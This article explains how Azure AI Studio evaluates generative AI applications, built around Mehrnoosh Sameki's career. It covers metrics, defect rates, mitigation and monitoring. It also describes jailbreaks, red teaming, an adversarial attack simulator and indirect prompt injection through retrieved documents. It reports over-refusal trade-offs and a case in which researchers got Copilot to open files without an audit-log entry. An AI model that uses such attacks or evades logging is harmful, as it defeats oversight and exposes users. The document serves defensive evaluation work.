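# Mehrnoosh Sameki on evaluating generative AI applications in Azure AI Studio

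## Who is Mehrnoosh Sameki, and why did she say generative AI needed new evaluation tools?

Mehrnoosh Sameki is a computer scientist and product manager at Microsoft who works on tools for testing artificial intelligence systems. She helped start several open-source tools that find errors and unfairness in predictive models. She later led the work on evaluation in Azure AI Studio, Microsoft's platform for building applications on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and generate text in reply to a prompt.

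Companies that use an LLM usually build a generative AI application around it, with its own instructions, data sources, filters and interface. For example, when a customer asks an insurer's assistant about a policy, the software adds the developer's standing instructions (the system message) to the question, and often looks up the relevant policy documents and adds those too. It sends everything to the model, then filters the reply before showing it. Any of these steps can introduce a fault, so the same model may do well in one company's application and badly in another's.

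Microsoft's customers could build and test such applications in Azure AI Studio. Microsoft renamed it Azure AI Foundry in November 2024, and by June 2026 Kohlmeier (2026), a Microsoft product manager, was calling it "Microsoft Foundry". Some sources use more than one name. For example, Microsoft's *Evaluation of generative AI applications with Azure AI Foundry* uses "Azure AI Studio" in its description.

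Sameki earned her doctorate at Boston University. On her homepage, she describes her thesis subject as text, image and video analysis "powered by the crowd", meaning by many online workers who each do a small part of the labelling. Her papers from those years cover how to divide a fixed budget among workers who judge the sentiment of political tweets, and how to predict the quality of a worker's drawing from how the worker behaves. Much of this research dealt with getting reliable labels from people, a problem she met again in her later work on generative AI. She then worked as a data scientist at the online retailer Rue Gilt Groupe before joining Microsoft. Since 2020, she has also taught responsible AI at Boston University as an adjunct assistant professor.

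QCon London's *Mehrnoosh Sameki*, a speaker biography from March 2023, describes her as a principal PM manager leading responsible AI tools for Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's platform for conventional models. By November 2024 she had moved to generative AI, writing in Microsoft's *Mehrnoosh Sameki*, her speaker page for the company's Ignite conference, that she led "the Generative AI Evaluation area and tools within Azure AI Studio". Her later public work concerns AI agents, programs in which a model takes actions with software tools as well as writing text. She and Sebastian Kohlmeier wrote Microsoft's *Achieve End-to-End Observability in Azure AI Foundry* (2025), which announced evaluation and monitoring features for agents, and she is due to speak on agent evaluation at QCon AI New York on 16 December 2026. That post and QCon AI New York's speaker biography, *Mehrnoosh Sameki*, both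 still give her title as principal PM manager, but the biography repeats the 2023 text, including the mention of Azure Machine Learning, so it is weak evidence of what she does now.

### The tools for predictive models

Before 2023, Sameki worked on tools for models that take a row of data about a person and return a category or a number, such as a decision to grant or refuse a loan. The best known is Fairlearn, a Python library for group fairness, which means comparing a model's results across groups of people defined by sex, age or another sensitive attribute. The user supplies the true outcomes, the model's predictions and the sensitive attribute. Fairlearn then computes a measure such as the error rate for each group and reports the differences.

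There are several definitions of fairness to choose from. Write Ŷ for the model's decision, Y for the true outcome and A for the group. Demographic parity holds when P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group a, which means every group gets the favourable decision at the same rate. Equalized odds holds when P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) is the same for every group at each value of y. Sameki gave the example of hiring, where equalized odds means that qualified men and women are accepted at the same rate, and unqualified men and women are rejected at the same rate. Fairlearn can also produce several versions of a model and plot each one's fairness against its performance. The people responsible then decide how much accuracy they would give up for fairness.

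Sameki calls herself a co-founder of Fairlearn, though sources differ on who led its product work. *Fairlearn* (Bird, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) traces the project to a software package that accompanied a research paper on fair classification. Some of the paper's authors took the package to industry and found that practitioners more often needed help assessing fairness than an algorithm for repairing it. Microsoft credits Sarah Bird, a colleague of Sameki's, with leading Fairlearn's product development, while an earlier conference biography, Data Council's *Mehrnoosh Sameki*, says Sameki led the product efforts on Fairlearn and InterpretML. In a later paper, also titled *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023), the library's maintainers name both women among six people who made critical contributions to the initial project, and add that Fairlearn has had governance independent of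 Microsoft since 2021.

She described the other tools in InfoQ's *Mehrnoosh Sameki on Responsible AI*, a podcast interview with Roland Meertens. InterpretML, to which she contributed, explains predictions by ranking the factors that most influenced them, either across all cases or for one person. Error Analysis finds the groups on which a model fails. Companies that may not collect sensitive attributes can use it because it can identify a poorly served group by other features its members share.

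Sameki gave the example of a model that is 95% accurate overall but wrong 95% of the time for Middle Eastern women under 40. The figures are invented, but both could be true of the same model. If a test set of 10,000 people includes 100 such women, the model gets 95 of them wrong. An overall accuracy of 95% means 500 errors in total, so the other 9,900 people account for 405, an error rate of about 4.1%. Leaving the 100 women out of the test would raise overall accuracy only from 95% to 95.9%, so someone who looked only at that number would not notice how often the model fails for them.

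The Responsible AI Dashboard combines these tools and adds two more. One estimates cause and effect from past data, and the other finds the smallest change to a person's details that would reverse the model's prediction. Sameki said the dashboard works with essentially any model if the developer supplies a prediction function in the format of scikit-learn, a common Python library. Such functions normally return a label, a number or a probability, but an LLM returns paragraphs. Bird and colleagues had already stated in 2020, before chatbots became popular, that Fairlearn could not directly mitigate stereotyping or denigration. Their example of denigration was a chatbot that learns hate speech from malicious users.

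### The argument of March 2023

Sameki and Meertens recorded the interview at the QCon London software conference the day before her talk there on 29 March 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. InfoQ (2023) released the interview on 23 May. Asked about models like ChatGPT, Sameki said the concerns were the same as before but the problem needed "fundamentally different tools".

Part of Sameki's case was that teams could no longer count on having known correct answers to test generative AI against. With a traditional model, a team sets aside some of its data along with the correct answers, called the ground truth. It then runs the model on the test cases without showing it those answers and compares the results. Sameki did not explain why this had changed for generative AI, but there are two difficulties. A company that takes a finished LLM from a supplier has often collected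 no training data for its task, so it has nothing to set aside. And an open-ended task, such as explaining a clause in an insurance policy, has many acceptable wordings, so a word-for-word comparison with any one of them would mark good answers as wrong.

Sameki proposed bringing stakeholders together to write a test set, or automating the writing. This deals with the first difficulty but leaves much of the second, because a list of questions does not establish how to score the replies. She did not propose in the interview that a language model should do the scoring, although Microsoft's tools later relied on this.

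She also slightly overstated the contrast with older models. Measuring demographic parity requires the model's decisions but not the true outcomes, and ranking the factors behind a prediction doesn't require true outcomes either. Some generated answers are also clearly right or wrong. For example, if an assistant misstates the deadline for a claim, a tester can catch the error by checking the known date. The features that Sameki and Kohlmeier announced in 2025 include a score that measures the completeness of an agent's response against ground truth. Teams can therefore still test a generative application against correct answers, but they will usually have to write those answers themselves.

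Sameki thought that how companies were deploying the models made testing more urgent. She had expected them to fine-tune LLMs, or train them further on their own data. Because this was expensive, they were mostly working zero-shot or few-shot, giving the model only instructions, or instructions with a few examples. Meertens remarked that a team could deploy an application this way in minutes, and Sameki agreed. Her conclusion that testing becomes "even more important" is reasonable, though she did not argue it at length. Training a model involves gathering data and watching the error rate, which teaches a team something about the model's weaknesses. A team that only writes a prompt can release its application without learning about them.

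The one danger Sameki singled out was over-reliance. She meant chiefly that of teams building with generative models, though the term often refers to users who believe whatever a chatbot tells them. Earlier teams had evaluated their models and reviewed the results with quality-assurance staff, but she said some people were now neglecting this because they were so surprised and excited by what generative models could do. She wanted them to think of the models as "our pets, our toys" and to keep up assessment, mitigation, monitoring and human involvement. This was her impression from her work, and she gave no figures on how common the neglect was.

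Sameki said that before deployment, teams should check that answers are grounded, leak no personal data such as email addresses or social security numbers, and contain no stereotyping, hate or demeaning language. She used "grounded" loosely, speaking of answers "grounded in the reality, whatever context it is" and treating groundedness as another name for the problem of inaccurate text. In the evaluation tools, groundedness has a narrower meaning, the degree to which the source text given to the model supports the response. An answer can be grounded in this sense and still be false, as when the insurer's assistant is given last year's policy document and repeats it accurately.

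Meertens then raised jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to make a model ignore its instructions or safety rules, and observed that people were getting around ChatGPT's refusals almost at once. Sameki answered that much more could be done, beginning with red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its faults. She expected red teaming mainly to provide material for further work. Testers look for patterns in the attacks that succeed. Developers then generate many more examples of each pattern and test whether better instructions to the model, or a program that processes its output, would stop that kind of attack. She left open whether better instructions would be enough. A red team's findings thus become test cases that developers can rerun after every change, which matters because a few successful attacks show that a fault exists but not how often it occurs.

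Meertens also suggested that a company could regain control by training a further model on the LLM's outputs, so that it owned a full training pipeline again. Sameki disagreed, saying this "defeats the purpose of that superfast deployment", and preferred ready-made filters together with measurement before release. She objected to the time and effort involved, but did not claim that a second model would work badly. She also did not object to adding a layer over the LLM, since the filters she recommended do the same.

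### What existed in 2023 and what came later

Most of what Sameki described for generative AI in March 2023 was a plan. Open-source tools for predictive models already existed, as did Microsoft's content moderation, which she said filtered sexist, racist, harmful and hateful language from a model's output. She said work was still needed on groundedness, leaks of personal data, jailbreak detection and the creation of test sets. "I think we as the tooling team need to step up", she said. She did not mention Azure AI Studio.

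The talk she gave the next day, "Responsible AI: From Principle to Practice!", seems to have focused more on existing tools. In her abstract for *Responsible AI*, Sameki (2023) promised best practices for the machine learning lifecycle and a look at open-source tools, and did not mention generative models. InfoQ later published the talk, and Stephen Downes, who writes on education and technology, summarised it in December 2023. His summary, downes.ca's *Responsible AI* (2023), says the talk moved from a set of principles to 17 goals and then to a demonstration of the Responsible AI Dashboard. It also says she reminded the audience that AI is many technologies with very different consequences, not only ChatGPT or LLMs. The talk therefore adds the link from company principles to working tools, while the argument about generative AI comes from the interview.

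Many people, including Sameki, developed the missing pieces over the following years. Microsoft's *Evaluation of generative AI applications*, part of the Azure AI Studio documentation, recommends checking a small dataset by hand until a given risk no longer appears, and only then moving to automated tests. It divides those tests into traditional machine learning measurements and AI-assisted evaluation, in which a language model scores the application's outputs following written grading instructions.

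Her idea of automating the test set is most fully developed in ASSERT, an open-source framework that Microsoft (2026) announced on 2 June 2026. A developer describes in ordinary language what an application should and should not do, and ASSERT turns the description into an editable list of permitted and forbidden behaviours, from which it generates test cases. Microsoft lists Sameki first of five people on the product management team, alongside more than twenty scientists as well as engineers and designers. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* reports that, across five behaviours and three models, the generated tests covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour as those from a simpler in-house method and found about 1.5 times as many cases worth inspecting.

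The developer produced those figures using its own baseline, and the gain in coverage is modest. Microsoft also acknowledges that vague requirements produce vague tests, and that invented conversations can miss failures that appear only in real use. In 2023 Sameki had offered stakeholders and automation as alternatives, but ASSERT needs both. Software can now write the test cases, but people who know the application still have to define what counts as a failure and correct the list of behaviours before the tests run.

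## How does Azure AI Studio measure the quality and risk of an application?

Sameki demonstrated the evaluation tools with presenter Seth Juarez on the AI Show, Microsoft's video series for developers. The episode, *LLM Evaluations in Azure AI Studio*, spends about three minutes on an overview, twenty on human evaluation and metrics in the web interface, and five on a code-first approach. Its description begins "Don't deploy your LLM application without testing it first!" The episode is undated, though its title suggests that it appeared before Microsoft renamed the platform in November 2024. Microsoft's 2024 documentation covers the tools in more detail.

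### One evaluation from start to finish

At its Ignite conference in November 2024, Microsoft divided an evaluation into a target, data and evaluators. The target is the model or application the developer wants to test. The data consist of inputs and the outputs they produced. An evaluator is a reusable component that takes a query, a response and sometimes a source text, and returns a score.

Suppose the insurer wants to test its policy assistant. Its developer can use a form in the web interface, following the steps in Microsoft's *How to evaluate generative AI apps with Azure AI Studio*. The developer first chooses what to evaluate. If the assistant is a flow, meaning a chain of prompts, models and code assembled in the Studio, the software can run it on a list of questions and collect the replies. Otherwise the developer uploads a file of replies the assistant has already given.

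The test data go in a CSV or JSON Lines file with one case per row. Microsoft's *Evaluation and monitoring metrics for generative AI* has a sample row for a camping equipment shop, with a query about which tent is the most waterproof, a passage from the product list, the application's response and a ground truth answer. The passage and the ground truth are optional, but some metrics require them.

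The developer then selects the metrics and maps the columns, telling the software which column holds the query, which holds the response, and so on. A mapping mistake can go unnoticed. If the developer mapped the ground truth column to the response field, the groundedness evaluator would grade the answers that the insurer's staff wrote, and probably give them high scores.

After the developer submits the form, the Studio scores every row and calculates totals. Microsoft's *How to view evaluation results in Azure AI Studio* recommends filtering for rows with low scores and looking for a pattern, such as the insurer finding that most of them concern travel policies. The developer could then change the system message, run the evaluation again and compare it with the first run. The interface can hide the rows on which the two runs agree. Human reviewers can mark individual scores as right or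 wrong with a thumbs up or down. Microsoft added this because a reviewer may disagree with the severity score the software gives to violent content.

Developers can run the same evaluation in code with Microsoft's *Azure AI Evaluation client library for Python*. They pass it a data file, a list of evaluators, the column mapping and, if they want new responses, the application itself. At Ignite, Microsoft also announced a preview feature that runs the evaluation automatically after each change to an application's code.

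### The metrics and what they need

In 2024, some of Azure AI Studio's built-in metrics counted the words that a response shared with a reference answer. The others used a language model to grade the response.

| Metric | Inputs | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| F1, ROUGE, BLEU, GLEU, METEOR | Response, ground truth | 0 to 1 |
| Groundedness, relevance, retrieval | Query, source text, response | 1 to 5 |
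| Coherence, fluency | Query, response | 1 to 5 |
| Similarity | Query, response, ground truth | 1 to 5 |
| Hateful and unfair, violent, sexual, and self-harm-related content | Query, response | Very low, low, medium, high |
| Protected (copyrighted) material, indirect attack | Query, response | True or false |

Microsoft has since changed some of the inputs. In October 2024 it stopped giving the source text to the relevance evaluator and the query to the fluency evaluator.

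F1 measures word overlap between the response and the ground truth by combining two fractions. Precision (P) is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the response, and recall (R) is the number of shared words divided by the number in the ground truth. The formula is F1 = 2PR/(P + R). In Microsoft's camping example, the response is "The Alpine Explorer Tent is the most waterproof", and the ground truth is "The Alpine Explorer Tent has the highest rainfly waterproof rating at 3000m". They share six words, counting repeats and ignoring capitals. The response has eight words and the ground truth has twelve, so P = 0.75, R = 0.5 and F1 = 0.6.

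The response would also score 0.6 if it called the tent the *least* waterproof, because neither "most" nor "least" appears in the ground truth. Related metrics refine the count but have similar limits. BLEU and GLEU compare short sequences of words, so word order matters. ROUGE puts more weight on how much of the ground truth the response covers, and METEOR accepts synonyms and different forms of a word. These metrics work best for short questions with one correct answer.

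For **AI-assisted quality** metrics, the customer deploys a judge model, which in 2024 could be a GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Davinci model. The evaluator inserts each row of test data into grading instructions and sends them to the judge, which returns a score from 1 to 5. The Studio averages the scores over all rows.

For groundedness, the judge's instructions call for a score of 5 when the answer follows logically from the source text, and a 1 when the source contradicts the answer or does not settle whether it is true. A true statement can therefore get the lowest score because it is missing from the documents, and the developer cannot tell from the score alone whether the assistant contradicted its source or went beyond it. Microsoft also offered a second version that runs on its own specially trained model and identifies which sentences lack support. By December 2025, Microsoft was using the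 name "Groundedness Pro" for a version that gives a pass-or-fail result.

Relevance measures whether the response addresses the main points of the query. For conversations without a ground truth, the judge first writes a reference answer from the retrieved documents and then compares the response with it. If the search found no relevant documents, the judge cannot write a reference answer, and under the 2024 instructions it should award a 5. The insurer's assistant could therefore get full marks for relevance when its search had failed.

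Developers of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) applications, which fetch documents for the model to base its answer on, also need the retrieval score, which measures whether those documents suit the question. Microsoft describes this score in two ways that do not match. In one, the software splits the query into separate questions, finds the fraction that the documents can answer and squares it, so documents that answer one question out of two score (1/2)² = 1/4. But the scale runs from 1 to 5, and under the printed instructions, the judge simply gives a number in that range.

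Coherence measures how well the sentences fit together, and fluency measures the grammar and wording of each sentence. Since neither evaluator receives the source text, a well-written answer about a policy clause that does not exist could score 5 on both. For similarity, the judge rates whether the response means the same as the ground truth, so this metric should catch the error about the least waterproof tent that F1 misses.

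Customers can read and adapt the grading instructions for the quality metrics. They can also write custom evaluators, as code or as a grading prompt. Microsoft's code examples measure response length and check for blocked words. The insurer could write a function to check whether every answer about claims includes the claims telephone number, and a grading prompt to check whether the answer mentions the relevant exclusions.

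**Risk and safety.** Sameki's colleague Minsoo Thigpen (2024) announced the preview of the risk and safety metrics on 28 March in *Introducing AI-assisted Risk and Safety evaluations in Azure AI Foundry*. She wrote that Microsoft had released the AI-assisted quality metrics the year before. She also presented the AI Show episode about the risk and safety metrics, *Automated safety evaluations for generative AI applications* (Juarez and Thigpen).

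For the risk metrics, Microsoft supplies and hosts the judge, which was a GPT-4 model in 2024. The judge returns a severity level and a written reason. Microsoft turns off its safety filters because the model has to read harmful text and sometimes write it. Customers cannot access the model directly. They can read the definition of each severity level, but unlike with groundedness, they cannot see or edit the full prompts.

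The levels depend on both the subject of a response and how the response treats it. If the insurer's assistant explains neutrally whether a policy covers injuries from an assault, the violence score should be very low. A response that threatens violence scores medium, and one that promotes terrorism scores high.

### The defect rate

The defect rate is the share of tested responses whose severity passes a chosen threshold. Microsoft sets the threshold at "Medium" by default, but its documentation is inconsistent about whether responses rated Medium count as defects.

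In a hypothetical test of 200 responses, 160 score very low, 24 low, 12 medium and 4 high. If the threshold is medium, the defect rate is (12 + 4)/200 = 8% when medium responses count as defects, and 4/200 = 2% when only higher ones do. In its guide to the metrics, Microsoft counts responses "at and above" the threshold, which gives 8%. In its instructions for running an evaluation, it counts those "above" the threshold, and Thigpen counts those whose severity "surpasses" it. Taken literally, both give 2%.

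In its 2025 documentation, Microsoft described a scale from 0 to 7 on which very low is 0–1, low is 2–3, medium is 4–5 and high is 6–7. The default threshold is 3, and any higher score fails, so medium responses count as defects and the defect rate in the example is 8%. Medium responses probably counted in 2024 too, because Microsoft wrote in its March 2025 release notes that it chose the default thresholds for compatibility with earlier versions.

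In December 2025, however, Microsoft's guide to the results still referred ambiguously to responses "exceeding" a default threshold of medium. A developer who took this literally would think all 16 defects were high severity, when 12 were medium.

The defect rate also depends on settings that readers may not know. With a threshold of 1 instead of 3, the same 200 responses would have a defect rate of 40/200 = 20%. Since January 2025, the library has scored a conversation with several turns by its most severe turn, so one bad reply is enough to make the whole conversation a defect. Until July 2025, the risk evaluators scored the user's query together with the response, but by default they now score only the response. Defect rates from different times are therefore comparable only if the threshold, software version and other settings were the same.

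### Simulated attacks and jailbreaks

A defect rate is informative only if the test questions could draw out a harmful answer. Ordinary questions about insurance rarely would, so Thigpen's post recommends using either prompts from a company's own red team or an adversarial simulator. The simulator uses GPT-4 to play a hostile user, working from prompt templates that target particular risks. The developer writes a short function that connects the simulator to the application, then sets the number and maximum length of the conversations. The simulator produces a dataset of prompts and responses that a second model can grade.

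The defect rate depends on the mix of prompts in the test set. According to Microsoft's release notes, before November 2024 a developer who asked for 200 simulated results might get 140 about hate and unfairness, 40 about self-harm, and only 20 about violence and sexual content combined. Microsoft then changed the simulator to produce about 50 of each. Suppose an application gives a violent response to half of the prompts about violence and to no others. If 10 of the 200 prompts are about violence, its defect rate for violence is 5/200 = 2.5%. If 50 are, the same application has a defect rate of 25/200 = 12.5%. A defect rate from simulated attacks is therefore useful for comparing two versions of an application on the same test set, but it does not estimate how often real users will see harmful content.

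The developer Pamela Fox (2025) ran the simulator and the safety evaluators on her own RAG applications. The applications often replied that the question had violated the content filter. Fox considered this reply very safe and took it as proof that the filter was working. The test therefore measured the whole application, including its filter. An assistant that refused every question would also get a perfect safety score, so developers need to read the risk metrics alongside the quality metrics.

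Microsoft measures resistance to jailbreaks by comparing responses to two versions of the same test set, because it found that a language model could not reliably label jailbreaks directly. The simulator produces both versions, one of which adds a known jailbreak to the user's first message, and the evaluators grade the responses to each. The jailbreak defect rate is the percentage of cases in which the added jailbreak led to a higher severity on any of the four content risks.

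This measure is stricter than the ordinary defect rate in one way. It counts a rise in severity from very low to low as a jailbreak defect, even though a low-severity response passes the ordinary test. But it is narrower than Microsoft's definition of a jailbreak, which includes making a model depart from its intended task. If a user tricked the insurer's assistant into writing essays or revealing its system message, the comparison would miss it because the severity of harmful content would not rise.

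A separate evaluator covers indirect attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the application retrieves, such as a file attached to a claim. The evaluator reports whether the attack succeeded and whether it involved manipulated content, intrusion into a system or information gathering.

### Images, agents and the evaluators of 2026

In a December 2024 preview, Microsoft extended the risk evaluators to images. The evaluators can grade an image that a model generates from text, a written reply to a picture, or a meme whose words and image may be harmful in combination.

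In spring 2025 Microsoft added two risk evaluators for text (Microsoft, 2025). One checks generated code for security vulnerabilities, and the other checks for "ungrounded attributes", meaning unsupported claims about a person's emotional state or demographic group. If the insurer's assistant summarised a phone call and called the customer angry, the second evaluator should flag the summary only if nothing in the transcript supported that description.

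Microsoft added the first evaluators for agents to the library in March 2025. An agent can write a clear, polite confirmation after opening a claim on the wrong policy, and an evaluator that checks only the text would miss the error. Tool call accuracy therefore grades how the agent uses its software tools. Task adherence measures whether the agent kept to its assigned task, and intent resolution measures whether it dealt with what the user wanted. Tool call accuracy at first graded each call separately and combined the results into a score from 0 to 1, but since July 2025 it has graded all the calls in a turn together, from 1 to 5. In September 2025 Microsoft began replacing the adversarial simulator with its AI Red Teaming Agent, which automates both the attacks and the scoring.

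By March 2026, Microsoft was recommending different combinations of measures for different applications. For RAG, it suggested retrieval, groundedness, relevance and content safety. For agents, it suggested tool call accuracy, task adherence, intent resolution and content safety. For translation, where reference texts are often available, it still recommended BLEU and METEOR, along with fluency and coherence.

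In mid-2026, Microsoft listed ten risk and safety evaluators, including two previews that work only for agents. One checks whether an agent takes actions that its developer has prohibited. The other checks for leaks of sensitive data, such as financial details, health records and personal identifiers. In March 2023, Sameki had named leaks of personal data as a problem that still needed work, and none of the built-in metrics of 2024 measured them. Because the new leak evaluator needs a record of the agent's tool calls, a company with a simple chatbot would still have to write its own check for leaked data.

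## How do measurement, mitigation and monitoring fit together, and how do they relate to Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard?

In her March 2023 interview, Sameki said teams should combine assessment, mitigation, monitoring and a human in the loop. That December, her colleague Sarah Bird described a similar sequence in *Infuse responsible AI tools and practices in your LLMOps* (2023), a Microsoft post on running LLM applications. Bird wrote that developers need to "identify, measure, mitigate, and monitor" risks such as ungrounded answers, harmful content and jailbreaks.

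Bird's sequence divides Sameki's "assessment" into identifying the faults an application might have and measuring how often they occur. The division is useful because an evaluator measures only the faults someone thought to test for. Sameki lists human involvement separately, while Bird discusses it mainly as part of the interface. Bird does not mention Sameki's list, so the similarity may come from shared practice at Microsoft.

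Bird distinguished these risks from ordinary software problems such as access control, which she described as deterministic. An LLM can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, so a team needs scores from many test cases, and needs them again after each change.

### One fault from discovery to repair

Suppose the insurer's staff notice that the assistant has promised a customer that missed connections are covered, though the travel policy does not mention them. To find out how common the fault is, the team tests the assistant with 200 questions about the insurer's policies. Thirty answers, or 15%, score below 3 for groundedness. The team compares each one with the passage the search supplied. In 22 cases the passage was relevant, but the model added information that was not in it. In the other eight the search returned an irrelevant passage, and the model answered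 from its general knowledge.

The team now has to choose a mitigation. Bird described four layers at which developers can add one: the model, the safety system, the system message and grounding, and the user experience. The platform usually supplies the protections in the model and the safety system, which many applications can share. Developers have to design the other two layers for their own application.

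At the model layer, the team could read the suppliers' documentation, compare benchmark results and switch to another model. If it switched, it would have to repeat all its other tests. Some suppliers train their models to avoid harmful replies, but Bird considered this insufficient for most applications.

The safety system she described was Azure AI Content Safety, a set of separate classifiers that screen both the user's prompt and the model's reply. In late 2023 they checked for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and detection of jailbreaks and protected material was in preview. None of these checks would stop the assistant from making up travel cover in a polite reply.

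The system message and grounding layer suits this fault better. The team can improve the search to address the eight irrelevant passages and rewrite the instructions to address the 22 additions. *Evaluating and designing responsible AI systems for the real world* (Jepchumba, 2024), a slide deck on Microsoft's methods, gave sample rules for this purpose. One requires the model always to search the relevant documents when a user wants information, whatever information it already has. Another forbids it to assume or change dates and times.

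At the user experience layer, the team could link each answer to the policy clause and warn customers that the assistant makes mistakes. A customer might then catch the error about missed connections. The groundedness score would not improve, because it is based only on the answer and its source. The team would have to watch people use the assistant to find out whether the links help.

After changing the search and the instructions, the team runs the same 200 questions and finds eight low scores, or 4%, a clear improvement on 30. A further drop from eight to six would be weak evidence of improvement, since chance alone typically moves a count of that size by two or three. The team should also try some new questions, because it designed the fix after reading the old failures, and check relevance, in case the assistant now avoids mistakes by declining to answer.

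Jepchumba gave figures for such a sequence for a different fault, copying from news articles, lyrics and books. The defect rate was 67% with no instruction. Telling the model not to copy lowered it to 43%, and telling it to give a short summary instead lowered it to 12%. A rule that switched the assistant to summarising search results whenever a user asked for such content brought the rate below 1%. The slides do not include the number of prompts tested or whether the answers remained useful. The results suggest that wording matters a great deal, and that a prohibition works better when it comes with an alternative.

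Mitigations can cause problems that the original test does not measure. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the company tested an image generator first without filters, then with them, and then against harder prompts. When testers found that the model sometimes added children to scenes without being asked, the team made the filter more sensitive, accepting that it would also block some harmless pictures. That trade-off is reasonable for child safety, but an insurer that made its assistant equally cautious might leave many customers without an answer.

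The same report describes a closer parallel to the insurer's assistant, a web agent that Microsoft's marketing staff run to answer customers' questions about products, prices and licences. The teams responsible for it run automated groundedness and safety evaluations, and halt deployment if the results miss their quality bars. They release changes in stages, link answers to source material and let customers switch to a human agent. Microsoft does not give the quality bars or the scores, so the case shows how a company can build a groundedness test into its release decisions, but not how many bad answers the test prevented.

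### Monitoring after release

Sameki recommended monitoring because mistakes will happen even with the best intentions. She told InfoQ that feedback and monitoring loops let a team at least "be very fast to respond". Bird recommended it because data and people's behaviour change. For example, the insurer's test set may contain no questions about pet insurance because the company did not sell it when the team wrote them.

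According to Bird's post for Microsoft, in December 2023 developers could monitor a live application for groundedness, relevance, coherence, fluency and similarity, or add their own metrics. Similarity is harder to monitor than groundedness because it requires a ground truth answer, which customers do not supply with their questions. Groundedness can be checked against the source text, which the application already has.

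By 2024, developers could have the Studio score a sample of live answers for quality. They could also track token use (tokens are the pieces of text customers are charged for), response times and errors, and receive alerts. William Alpine, a product manager on Microsoft's responsible AI tooling team, presented these features in a talk listed as Global AI Community's *Evaluate, monitor, and continually improve GenAI apps for quality in production*.

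Sampling saves money because each quality score requires a call to the judge model, but it can miss rare faults. If the insurer's assistant answers 5,000 questions a day and one answer in 1,000 is ungrounded, customers receive five ungrounded answers a day. With a 10% sample, the chance of missing all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Sampling is therefore better for detecting a general decline in quality than for catching an occasional serious error.

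In its guidance for Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft recommends periodic red teaming and alerts when evaluation results fall below set thresholds. Developers can view these results in the same monitoring services they use for other software. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) also describes RAMPART, a tool that turns a red team's findings into repeatable tests, much as Sameki proposed in 2023.

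Microsoft now describes evaluation as continuous, mainly because of agents. An agent's risk can depend on the tools it has used, what it remembers and what it did several steps earlier, so testing single answers before release covers less of its behaviour.

Monitoring depends on complete records. Microsoft reports that outside researchers found a way to make its Copilot assistant open files without leaving an entry in the usual audit log, though a second logging system had captured the activity. Microsoft searched more than 90 million log entries and found no evidence of harm to customers, but its own monitoring had not revealed the gap. Outside reports therefore remain an important part of monitoring. Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and over 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases.

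### The Responsible AI Standard of 2022

The Responsible AI Standard governs how Microsoft builds its own AI systems. It does not bind the insurer or other Azure customers, although Sameki recommended it to outsiders as a starting point. In the second version, Microsoft (2022) divided six principles into 17 goals. Five come under accountability, three each under transparency, fairness, and reliability and safety, two under privacy and security, and one under inclusiveness.

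Most goals list steps that a team must take and document. For many goals, the team must also set "Responsible Release Criteria", which are targets that the system should meet before release. The team then evaluates the system and, if the system misses a target, changes the design or agrees on a plan with its reviewers. Goal RS3 requires teams to keep repeating the evaluations that Microsoft has marked as ongoing checkpoints. Microsoft's internal rules thus included a cycle of measurement, mitigation and monitoring before ChatGPT appeared.

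The Standard is older than the evaluators in Azure AI Studio and does not mention them. The table separates the matches Microsoft made from those inferred only by comparing the Standard's goals with the later tools.

| Goal | Tool | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|
| F1: quality of service; F2: allocation of resources and opportunities | Fairlearn, Error Analysis, InterpretML | Microsoft recommends them in the Standard |
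| F3: stereotyping, demeaning and erasing outputs | Red teaming; CheckList, a tool for testing language software | Microsoft recommends them in the Standard |
| F3: stereotyping, demeaning and erasing outputs | Evaluator for hateful and unfair content | Inferred |
| A3: fitness for purpose; RS1: reliability and safety guidance | Groundedness, relevance and other quality evaluators | Inferred |
| RS3: ongoing monitoring, feedback and evaluation | Production monitoring and alerts | Inferred |

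Sameki's clearest link to the Standard is therefore her earlier work. Microsoft recommends two tools she co-founded and a third she contributed to, each only where it suits the system.

### Three kinds of fairness harm

In her InfoQ interview, Sameki advised teams to make fairness concrete by asking what harm their system could do. She named harms of allocation, quality of service and representation. These correspond to the Standard's three fairness goals, and her examples of representational harm (stereotyping, demeaning language and erasing a population) closely follow the title of goal F3. She did not say she had taken them from the Standard, but the connection is a safe inference because she recommended the document later in the interview.

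**Quality of service** concerns whether a system works equally well for different groups. Under goal F1, a team sets a minimum performance level for every group and a maximum difference between groups. Microsoft calls this a disaggregated evaluation, meaning one with separate results for each group.

The Studio's usual average could hide such a difference, as overall accuracy did in Sameki's example of the women under 40. To find out whether the insurer's assistant works as well for people still learning English as it does for fluent speakers, the team would have to label each test question by group and calculate a separate average for each group.

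**Allocation** concerns who receives a resource or opportunity. Sameki included information among what a system might allocate unfairly. Goal F2 is narrower and covers systems that directly affect access to finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare. It would not normally apply to an assistant that explains policies, but it would apply if Microsoft built a system that approved or refused insurance applications.

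For F2, a team must set a limit on the difference between the rates at which groups receive the resource. In effect, this limits how far the rates can depart from demographic parity. Sameki's hiring example used equalized odds, which also accounts for who was qualified. The two measures can give different results when qualification rates differ between groups. Microsoft partly allows for this by letting teams document "justifiable factors" behind a remaining difference.

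**Representation** is the most relevant of the three to generated text, but Microsoft acknowledged in 2022 that methods for reducing these harms were less advanced than those for the other two. Goal F3 requires a plan, an evaluation and a report of the results, but no numerical release criteria. The later evaluator for hateful and unfair content can flag an insulting reply but is less suited to detecting erasure, which may be visible only across many replies. For example, if an assistant describes a married couple in 500 sample answers and the couple is always a man and a woman, there may be nothing wrong with any single answer.

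### What a score cannot settle

Some of the goals require work before a team has any output to score. Under goal A1, staff write an assessment of the system's effects on people, organisations and society, and reviewers approve it before development starts. Staff update it at least once a year, whenever they add a new use, and before each new release stage. Under A2, they report sensitive uses to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which can impose further requirements.

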